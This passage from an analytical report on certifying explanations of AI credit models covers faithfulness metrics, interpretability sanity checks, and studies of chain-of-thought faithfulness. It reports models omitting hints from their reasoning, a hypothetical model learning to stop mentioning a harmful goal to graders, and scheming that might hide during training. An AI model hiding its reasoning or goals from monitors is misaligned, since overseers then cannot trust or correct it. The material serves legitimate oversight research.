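| Chance of a flaw before the report | After a clean report, 80% detection | After a clean report, 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
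| 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 21.3% |

The final figures run from 0.2% to more than 21%, and a developer could defend any row that suited it. Different certifiers would also choose different rows. In its reviews of Anthropic's claims, METR mostly used verdicts such as "Agree", "Mostly agree" and "Uncertain" instead of numbers. According to Brinsa, it did estimate that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but called the figure subjective.

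One reply is that a certifier who avoids numbers is still guessing. Writing that an explanation "provides some additional comfort" also assumes a detection rate, but nobody can challenge that rate because it is unstated. This is a sound argument for stating assumptions, but not for trusting them.

A more useful reply is that the certifier does not need an exact weight. It needs to know whether the weight is large enough to affect the decision. With a 10% starting risk, 5% false alarms and a limit of 5% after a clean report, the method has to detect at least 55% of natural flaws:

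$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.45}{0.1 \times 0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.045}{0.900} = 5\%$$

People who disagree about whether the true rate is 70% or 90% can still agree on the certificate. In the trial with 20 planted flaws, the lower end of the range was 56%, so the method would barely qualify if natural flaws were as easy to find as planted ones. If natural flaws were even slightly harder to find, the certifier could not rule out a rate below 55% and would have to ask for a larger trial or certify only the claim about postcode.

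The starting risk is harder to defend because trials with planted flaws cannot measure it. A regulator could set one value for all credit models and revise it as certifiers find real flaws. This would stop developers from choosing a convenient figure and let two certifiers reach the same result from the same evidence, but the result would still depend on the accuracy of the regulator's estimate.

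A measured detection rate can also go out of date. Once a set of planted flaws is public, developers will adjust their methods until they find those flaws, and the rate will rise even if the methods are no better at finding anything else. The laboratory would therefore have to keep some planted flaws secret and replace them after each trial. METR similarly recommends that developers set aside some techniques for assessing alignment and never use them to improve a model.

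## Can the correctness of an explanation be measured?

A detection rate measures how often a method has been right about other models, but a certifier would rather have a score for the explanation it has been given. If competent assessors could compute such a score and get the same figure, a standard could set a pass mark, and explanations would meet the accountants' requirement for suitable criteria. Otherwise, certifiers can certify only narrower claims, such as what the model decides when only the postcode changes.

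Researchers have proposed many scores for faithfulness. The scores often contradict each other.

### Three measures that disagree

Let $s(x)$ be the strength of the model's case for refusing applicant $x$. Infidelity treats the attribution scores $a$ as forecasts. For a change $I$ to the inputs, the attributions imply that the refusal score will fall by $a^\top I$, and the measure compares this with the actual fall:

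$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(a^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

A lower value is better. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness look only at the set $R$ of inputs that the explanation singles out, usually those with the highest attributions. Write $x^{R}$ for the applicant with only those inputs kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the applicant with them removed:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

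If the explanation is correct, the refusal score should stay high when only the stated reasons are kept (low sufficiency) and fall sharply when they are removed (high comprehensiveness).

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these measures can conflict by constructing a model with four inputs. Suppose the inputs are debt, income, payment history and postcode, and that removing an input means replacing it with an approved applicant's value. The model gives these refusal scores:

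| Inputs kept at the applicant's own values | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except debt | 8 |
| All except income | 17 |
| All except payment history | 18 |
| All except postcode | 19 |
| Debt and income | 1 |
| Income and payment history | 7 |
| Payment history and postcode | 6 |
| Debt and postcode | 5 |

Three developers explain the same refusal. Each lists attributions for debt, income, payment history and postcode, in that order, and the two factors with the highest attributions count as the stated reasons.

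| Explanation | Attributions | Stated reasons | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | Debt, income | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | Income, payment history | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Payment history, postcode | 28 | 14 | **19** |

For B, keeping only income and payment history gives a score of 7, so sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Removing those two inputs and keeping debt and postcode gives a score of 5, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. The infidelity figures come from removing one input at a time. B predicts that removing debt will lower the score by 2, but the score actually falls by 12, and that error accounts for nearly all of B's infidelity of 25.5.

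A scores best on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. A developer who wanted to keep attention off postcode could submit A with its perfect infidelity score, and would not have to mention that C, which gives postcode as a main reason, scores best on comprehensiveness.

### What a measure has to specify

Nobody made an arithmetical mistake in this example. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims.

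The explanation "debt and income" can mean that the refusal depends on these two inputs, or that they are enough to produce it. A general requirement that explanations be accurate does not determine which meaning applies.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in a common form and find that each one specifies three things: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as agreement between the explanation and the model's response, and how to combine the results into one number. Infidelity, as used above, removes one input at a time and averages the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Another measure, faithfulness correlation, removes random groups of inputs and checks whether the score drops more when the removed inputs have higher attributions. If every attribution were twice as large as it should be, the explanation would do badly on infidelity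 but perfectly on faithfulness correlation.

On this account, the choice of measure depends on the use, so looking for the most accurate one is a mistake. Whoever picks a measure has to justify it from the explanation's form, the rules that govern the explanation and its purpose. The framework covers only attributions and lists of reasons for single decisions, and it evaluates them by the model's outputs, so it does not cover claims about a network's internal workings.

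### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

An American lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice giving the "principal reasons". This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and its purposes include discouraging discrimination and helping applicants correct errors or improve their applications. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, and it may choose its own method of selecting the reasons.

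Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed in 2022. The method groups related inputs into factors, for example by combining several measures of credit history into one. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses a version of SHAP to divide the difference in score among the factors, and names those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranks possible notices exactly as one measure of faithfulness would, so the bank's method already relies on a particular definition of a faithful notice.

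The law and its purposes give some guidance on the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, which favours comparing her with someone who only just qualified. One of the official examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a profile, but its illustration uses a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each input.

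Correctness is harder to measure when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's refusal score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. SHAP splits the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would remove the full 4, which is more than the applicant would gain by correcting either of the listed ones. If the figure for credit use is a clerical error, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

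Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it would fail when two faults are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one fault would leave the penalty in place, so the ranking would show no effect for either. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle how to treat such interactions, what should count as agreement, or how to combine the results. A regulator could impose one rule so that assessors reach consistent results, but some applicants would still not learn the reason that mattered most to them.

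### Scores that a meaningless explanation can pass

Different measures of correctness conflict too often for certifiers to tolerate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, reports that Tomsett and colleagues found that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another. The survey recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. That is sensible for researchers, but a certifier still has to decide which result to rely on. *XAI-Units* (2025) says that most measures show only roughly how a method compares with its competitors and don't give it an absolute grade.

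Some methods fail a much easier test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examined tools that highlight the parts of an image behind a classification. The researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the highlighting changed. It did not change for Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, whose pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed.

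The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize individual examples. Some tools still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. A certifier could use the first test by running the developer's analysis on a copy of the credit model with random weights. If postcode still scored zero, the tool would be useless for this purpose. Passing the test would show only that the tool's output depends on the model, not that it describes the model correctly.

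Similar problems have appeared in mechanistic interpretability. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list, in the hope that each feature stands for a concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, all four designs they tried reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

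They then tested autoencoders on real language models, fixing parts of the autoencoders at random values so that those parts could not learn. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. For making targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead, and in many settings the scores were again close to those for trained models. High scores are therefore weak evidence that anyone has found what the model computes.

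### Several mechanisms for one network

Correctness is even harder to measure if several incompatible explanations of a network are equally good. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "one or the other, but not both". The area 12 model follows the same pattern. It refuses only applicants who either live in area 12 or want a secured loan, but not both.

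The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. As the two hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

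These networks are far simpler than a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger networks may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network that recognised handwritten digits.

Some certificates do not require a unique explanation. Every circuit that computes the area 12 pattern must use both inputs, so location matters according to all the competing explanations. These explanations differ on which units compute the pattern and in what steps. A certifier could certify what they have in common, but would have no grounds for certifying one developer's account of the steps.

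In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much this matters for documents filed under the EU AI Act. The study used GPT-2 small, an early language model, on one task, which was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make when searching for a circuit, using only options from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

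Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement. Two of these picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a statement be fit to file only if

$$\frac{\text{analyses that give the most common statement}}{\text{all analyses that give a statement}} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

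where $\alpha$ is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. Even a generous tolerance of 20% would require 80% agreement. Fixing the most influential choice, the evaluation measure, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. When Mahale dropped all mention of size and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% still disagreed.

The circuits did contain information, since random circuits of equal size disagreed more often. The study covers one model and one task, and just over half of the surviving analyses used the same evaluation measure. The proposed rule tests agreement, not truth, so a method that always gave the same wrong answer would pass. The rule is still a useful minimum because it applies the accountants' demand for consistent results directly to explanations.

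### Models with a known answer

The best response to these results is to build models whose mechanism is known in advance and score explanations against it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this for one of the five models in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. They trained the model to perform the sentence-completion task with a particular circuit, then used each method to rank the model's connections by importance. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.44.

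One method scored only 0.28, worse than random, even though it measures the effect of each connection exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done worse because it is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples. But the same method came first on the same task on GPT-2 small, where there is no answer key, so a certifier who had seen only that result would have chosen it.

For the other four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, the benchmark can measure only how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, or whether altering a supposed concept inside the model changes its answers as predicted. It still separates good methods from bad ones, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on the benchmark, found that combining methods and filtering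 out unstable components worked particularly well. Researchers can use the scores to improve their methods, but the scores cannot yet support a certificate.

Verbal explanations can also be checked against known answers. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) assembled 84 partly artificial circuits with notes on what 163 of their components do. Language-model agents recovered useful descriptions of them, though none of the four underlying models was best throughout. The researchers also applied the approach to an arithmetic circuit that Llama-3-8B learned in ordinary training.

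Certifiers most need to know whether results carry over from built models to ordinary ones, and Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence on this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They tested the usual faithfulness score for circuits, which measures how closely the model's output stays the same when all signals outside a circuit are replaced. In pairs of equally large circuits found by automated methods, they counted how often the better score went to the circuit that matched the model's answers less well on new prompts.

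| Replacement for outside signals | Wrong preference, built models | Wrong preference, ordinary language models |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from another prompt | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average signals | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The score was wrong more often on ordinary models in every row. The two groups of models also differed in their tasks, so the gap may not be due to training alone. When the replacement signals came from another prompt, the mistakes on ordinary models were usually small, reducing agreement by about one or two percentage points on average. Geng and colleagues attribute many of these mistakes to the replacement, which changes the circuit's operating conditions. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected cases.

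Matching a model's answers is evidence that a circuit summarizes the model well, but it does not show that the circuit is the model's true mechanism. In nine of the ten built models, circuits found by one popular method matched the model's answers more often, on average, than the mechanism the builders had put in did.

### Certificates for faithfulness and stability

Shakhovska and colleagues prove that prediction tests on sampled data can miss a compromised model, and they propose certifying explanations directly. Their certificate would require a lower bound on faithfulness to stay above one threshold and an upper bound on instability to stay below another. They would calculate both bounds from a calibration sample, and the bounds would hold with a chosen probability as long as new cases resemble that sample.

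To measure instability, they summarise how much each input matters across a reference set as a list of numbers $p$, and compare it with an earlier list $p_0$. For a language model, the measure is

$$S = 1 - \cos(p, p_0)$$

which is zero if the two lists have the same proportions. In the experiment on Telegram posts, a similar measure rose from 0.13 with 4,000 training examples to 0.33 with 300, well over the limit of 0.20. The usual guarantee on the model's predictions still held at that point, so the measure gave a warning that prediction tests did not.

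SHAP values always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average, which is why faithfulness is supposed to be exact for simple additive models and collections of decision trees. In the paper's linear model, they added up almost perfectly. But they also add up in the area 12 example, where SHAP assigned the whole difference of 0.15 to the applicant's loan type and a misleading zero to her postcode.

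Measuring an explanation's stability does not establish that it is correct. Guided BackProp would look extremely stable because it gives nearly the same picture whatever the network's weights. The explanation measure for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest model in the experiments, was also stability. A lender could use a certificate based on stability to check whether an explanation has drifted since the last inspection, provided that someone had established by other means that the original was correct.

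### What would settle the question

Some claims in an explanation can already be checked. A certifier can count how many decisions change when the postcode changes, and a computer can prove that a set of inputs is enough to determine a monotonic model's decision. It is still an open question whether any score shows how well a short account describes the workings of a large network.

A convincing trial would fix the whole measure before anyone saw the models, including the comparisons, the rule for agreement, the method of aggregation and the pass mark. A separate team would supply unfamiliar models and explanations of how they work. After scoring the explanations, the assessors would test each one on new inputs and interventions, and count how many led to false predictions. Suppose 100 explanations pass and 100 fail. If 28 of the first group and 30 of the second are wrong, the score is useless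 for certification, however consistently assessors can calculate it. If the figures are 3 and 40, a certifier has good reason to use the score and can state an error rate on the certificate.

The trial would need explanations from randomised models as a control, and the team would have to set the test questions independently of the explanations. Kim and colleagues point out that when the questions come from the explanation, one that describes a few simple behaviours may face easier tests than one that describes a broader policy. A second group of analysts should repeat the scoring with its own defensible settings. The models should range from small ones with known mechanisms to the largest that developers will make available. If the score's advantage shrank as the models grew, success on small models would not justify certifying large ones.

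Mahale has taken a small step in this direction by publishing a plan for a second study, on Pythia-160m, that sets the criteria for a successful replication before the first run. The study will test whether analysts agree about another small model, which is easier to establish than whether they are right.

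## Can an explanation mislead without anyone lying?

Even if explanations could be scored reliably, the developer would still choose which one to submit. It could run a dozen competent analyses of the credit model, find that postcode matters in some of them, and submit one of the others without stating anything false.

Signatures and penalties deter lying, but they do little to prevent unnoticed tool errors or to stop a developer from picking the most convenient of several defensible results. This is partly why the five positions differ. A certifier that mainly fears dishonest developers will value a signed statement, while one that expects honest developers with unreliable tools will want tests or will disregard the explanation.

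### When the developer picks the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, such as a refused loan, the lender knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has a reason to prefer one that gives her no grounds to do so. This distinction may explain some of the disagreement among the practitioners Fresz and colleagues interviewed, since those with good experiences had used explanations to find faults during development. A developer seeking a certificate is in a position closer to the lender's.

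Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique "true" reason for a decision, because each explanation method highlights a different property of the model and nothing in the mathematics makes one property the right one. They applied four methods to the same prediction by a model that estimated people's incomes from 12 inputs. SHAP gave a large role to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest to the ninth. An explanation also depends on the chosen settings and comparison data. In a constructed example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone instead of with her own group moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

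The developer also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could give a different explanation for each model even when the prediction was the same. If both models predict well enough, an outsider has no obvious reason to object to either.

Counterfactual explanations leave even more choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different ones for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. Suppose a refused applicant could have got the loan with either a higher income or a different postcode, and the lender's letter mentions only income. She cannot show that the lender should have mentioned the postcode unless a rule ranks the two.

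A certifier has more access than an applicant, but Bordt and colleagues think this makes the developer's explanation redundant rather than verifiable. A certifier that can submit applications can check whether the explanation is consistent with the model's decisions, but it could use the same access to test the effect of postcode directly. With the source code and training data, it can also confirm that the developer ran a recognised tool with sensible settings, but it cannot show whether other sensible settings would have given a more correct answer. Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore the provider's explanations and design their own tests.

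This argument works best against loosely worded claims, such as "postcode had little importance", which can be true by one measure of importance and false by another. A certifier can remove much of the developer's freedom by fixing an exact claim, such as the one about changing only the postcode, before the developer runs its analysis. The experiments show that this freedom exists but not how often developers exploit it, and they cover only single decisions by models with tabular inputs.

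A developer may even choose a model because of its explanation. Suppose it trains 100 equally accurate networks, 80 of which use postcode. SHAP gives postcode a zero for 8 of those 80 and for 19 of the 20 that do not use it. If the developer installs one of the 27 networks with a zero, the chance that its network uses postcode falls from 80% to about 30%. The 30% already takes the zero into account, so a certifier who started from that figure and then counted the zero in the network's favour would be counting the same evidence twice.

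### Does the reasoning text mention what mattered?

If a language model reads the applications, its chain of thought can leave out something that influenced its output without anyone deciding to omit it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the hint is mentioned in the chain of thought.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the best-known experiment, by Chen and colleagues (2025). They put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the rate from the same study as under 20%, possibly because it refers to particular conditions rather than averages.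 Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the amount of detail in an explanation does not show that it is complete. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models and got higher figures. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six types of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

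DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests three possible reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first study, and his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge matters, because a second procedure, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same texts.

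The rates also depended on the kind of hint:

| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

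The sixth type only reordered the options and influenced too few answers to compare. The second row is the most worrying for the lender. A note in the file saying that an experienced loan officer expects a refusal is an ordinary kind of influence, and by this measure a model might fail to mention it in its reasoning almost half the time.

A certifier who received only the reasons written for applicants could miss influences mentioned in the reasoning text. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

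Hint experiments may also become less useful as models stop falling for hints. Mayne and colleagues, whose prediction tests gave a more favourable picture of self-explanations, quote Anthropic's admission about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They also found that when models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, while changes in race or sex made little difference. They conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated reasoning into words and were not hiding a social bias.

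In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has "little confidence" that any leading model's reasoning text is complete and accurate. It makes the weaker claim that if a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, it probably did not reason at length about information missing from the text. The model would have had to process that information internally, which limits how elaborate its hidden reasoning could be. This offers some reassurance about complicated secret plans but very little about the use of postcodes, because a model can mark down an applicant from area 12 without writing out any reasoning.

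### What the developer knows about the training

Two models could write the same reasoning text and deserve different amounts of trust because their developers trained them differently. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for good results over many attempts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model keeps whatever reasoning helps it get there, including reasoning that looks bad. OpenAI, in a post on evaluating the monitorability of chains of thought, compares this to a private space where a person can think without punishment. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. It could then write about income and debt because that text scored better, even if postcode still affected its decisions.

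The amount of training also matters. OpenAI's post on controllability reports how well models can shape their reasoning text on request. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, and models given longer to think also had less control. OpenAI regards low control as good for monitoring because it makes the reasoning text harder for a model to disguise.

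A certifier cannot detect any of this from the text, and the developer may not know it either. Anthropic disclosed in April that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error affected computer use, office work and some science tasks, and had also affected two earlier models. Anthropic did not know how much it had changed the model's reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts this as one of three such incidents. The others were a smaller technical error that affected Opus 4.6 and a case of unclear priorities with Opus 4, which METR's questions had revealed.

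Anthropic later found more sources of exposure and acknowledged that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, quotes new exposure estimates of 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. The figure for Mythos Preview may be lower than in April because it counts only episodes that the company used for training. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now thinks the exposure substantially reduced how well people can monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

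The company did not knowingly make a false statement in any of these cases. An officer could have signed "we do not train on the chain of thought" in good faith and been wrong.

An inspection might have caught the largest error. Redwood Research estimates that someone who examined 100 random samples of what the reward code received, and knew what to look for, would probably have noticed it. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that at least one turns up in the sample is

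$$1 - 0.92^{100} > 99.9\%$$

At 0.2%, the chance is only 18%. For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that edits only the reasoning text and checks whether the reward changes. A certifier could ask for the results of both checks, but most lenders buy their language model from another company and have no access to its training.

OpenAI has had the same problem. It disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines that disclosure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and that the model's monitorability score had stayed fairly constant.

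The reviewer mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely, but described how it could occur despite both findings. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only for those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average scores stayed the same. OpenAI staff thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. They also left the scale of the training out of the post because it was commercially sensitive, so an outsider cannot tell how much a weak pressure could have changed.

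### Outside assessment of a training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published in July, proposes that outsiders examine how a developer trained a model as well as the finished product. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Signs of scheming might appear halfway through training and disappear from view before release. The proposal contains three kinds of assessment:

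- **Checkpoint evaluations** test versions of the model saved during training. The developer can run an outsider's tests or give the outsider direct access.
- **Data inspections** cover the training examples, the tasks, the reward signals and records of the model's attempts.
- **Process reviews** cover the developer's decisions during training, including what it noticed, what it changed and why.

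Process reviews are the most relevant to explanations. A developer that finds alarming passages in the reasoning text may add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Each correction can be sensible, but Apollo Research argues that many of them together are hard to distinguish from training the model directly to write acceptable reasoning. Nobody yet knows how many corrections are too many, so an assessor could report them but would have no threshold for passing or failing them.

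Apollo Research argues that developers have little commercial reason to look for such problems, and that outsiders cannot trust a favourable finding based on secret data. An independent assessor could inspect the data and publish only the conclusion. The assessment could run alongside training without delaying a release. But developers will hesitate to share their most valuable secrets with inexperienced assessors, who cannot gain experience without access. Apollo Research suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two neighbouring versions. It intends to offer these assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them.

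Even a complete record of one training run might not be enough. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from its earlier models, so habits of reasoning can pass from one model to the next. The lender's certifier would need to know about the supplier's earlier models too, or accept an incomplete history.

### The explanations that nobody submits

A developer can also mislead by leaving out its failed attempts. If it tries to trace the circuits behind 60 types of refusal, gets a clear result for 15, and submits only those, the network will seem well understood to the certifier. The other 45 may be the types in which location interacts with something else, since interactions make circuits harder to trace.

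In Mahale's experiments on GPT-2 small, only 48% of the combinations of choices produced a statement at all. The success rate for a credit network could be very different.

Suppose the developer's explanations cover a share $s$ of all refusals, and the certifier establishes that postcode decided a share $e$ of those. The certifier knows nothing about the refusals without an explanation, so the share of all refusals that postcode decided lies between

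$$s\,e \quad \text{and} \quad s\,e + (1 - s)$$

If the explanations cover a quarter of refusals and postcode decided none of that quarter, postcode could still have decided anywhere from zero to 75% of all refusals. With 95% coverage, it could have decided at most 5%. A certifier who does not know the coverage $s$ learns nothing about refusals in general, however good the explanations are.

In Redwood Research's review of OpenAI, the author asked how convincing the evidence would be under three assumptions: that any missing information would support the company, that readers should use only what they had, or that the company had chosen what to report in order to persuade them. The evidence looked very reasonable under the first assumption but failed to convince under the third. A certifier could likewise ask whether a file of successful explanations would still be convincing if the developer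 had selected them from 200 attempts.

A log of attempted explanations helps only if it is complete. A better safeguard is for the certifier to pick 50 of the model's refusals at random, ask the developer to explain all of them, and count every failure. If the developer explains 14, the certifier can report 14 out of 50 and will not mistake a few well-understood cases for an understanding of the model.

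### Which positions protect against what

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg warn that developers can also falsify explanations. A certifier therefore has to consider deliberate falsification as well as honest error and favourable selection. The five positions protect against these to different degrees.

| Position | Honest error | Favourable selection | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give explanations no weight | Protected, because the certificate does not use them | Protected | Protected |
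| Certify the procedure and signature | Catches careless work, but not a faulty tool | Good if the log is complete | Deters it if discovery is likely |
| Test predictions on decisions | Finds errors that change decisions often enough to appear in the sample | Good if the certifier sets the claims and draws the cases | Exposes false predictions if the tested model is the one in use |
| Demand access and technical proof | Access can refute an explanation; proof of origin cannot | Stops changes of method or model after the developer commits, but not before | Strong against substituted models and altered results |
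| Weigh explanations in a safety case | Allows for error if trials have measured it | Weak unless the trials copied the developer's selection | Weak, because trials normally use honest analysts |

The sceptics' row looks best because sceptics don't rely on explanations at all. But they also certify less, because they don't have the resources to test some claims about proxies and internal reasoning.

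Selective reporting can make a detection rate misleading even when it was measured in a sound trial. Suppose a trial with planted flaws shows that a method detects 80% of them. If a developer runs five such analyses and submits one that found nothing, a flaw escapes whenever at least one of the five misses it. If the analyses' errors are independent, the effective detection rate falls from 80% to $0.8^5$, or 33%. With the starting risk of 10% used earlier, the risk after a clean report is about 7%, not 2.3%. Each analysis was sound, but the certifier applied the trial's result to a developer who chose which analysis to submit, unlike the analysts in the trial.

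For the credit network, a certifier can cover most of the gaps if it sets the claim about postcode, tests that claim on cases it selects, and uses technical attestation to confirm which model is running. Liability then mainly decides who pays if something still goes wrong. A purchased language model is harder to certify, because testing its decisions doesn't show whether its supplier rewarded tidy reasoning. Unless the supplier or an outside assessor discloses this, a chain of thought that never mentions postcode should count as almost no evidence that the model ignored it.

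## How reliance on suppliers' evidence has worked in other industries

Certifiers in other fields have also had to decide how to treat suppliers' claims that they could not check. The closest precedent is banking, where lenders have long bought models whose workings the seller keeps secret.

### Vendor models in banks

From 2011 to 2026, the main American guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC (2011), the regulator of national banks. It called for a vendor to give the bank evidence of how it had developed the model, test results, and a statement of the model's limitations. Because the bank might not see the code, it might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes) and on benchmarking against other models. The guidance also called for the bank to compare the model's predictions with what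 happened to its own customers.

A lender that followed this guidance could learn a good deal about a purchased credit model. SR 11-7 recommended varying several inputs at once, which would expose an interaction like the one between area 12 and unsecured loans. Comparing the model with the lender's own scorecard might reveal groups of applicants whom the two treat differently. Agreement between the two would be weaker evidence, because models trained on the same biased loan records would probably agree. The OCC warned that a close match could give a bank a "false degree of comfort".

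These checks help the bank judge whether the model is good enough to use, but a model could pass them all even if the vendor's explanation of why it refuses people was wrong. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until they were fixed.

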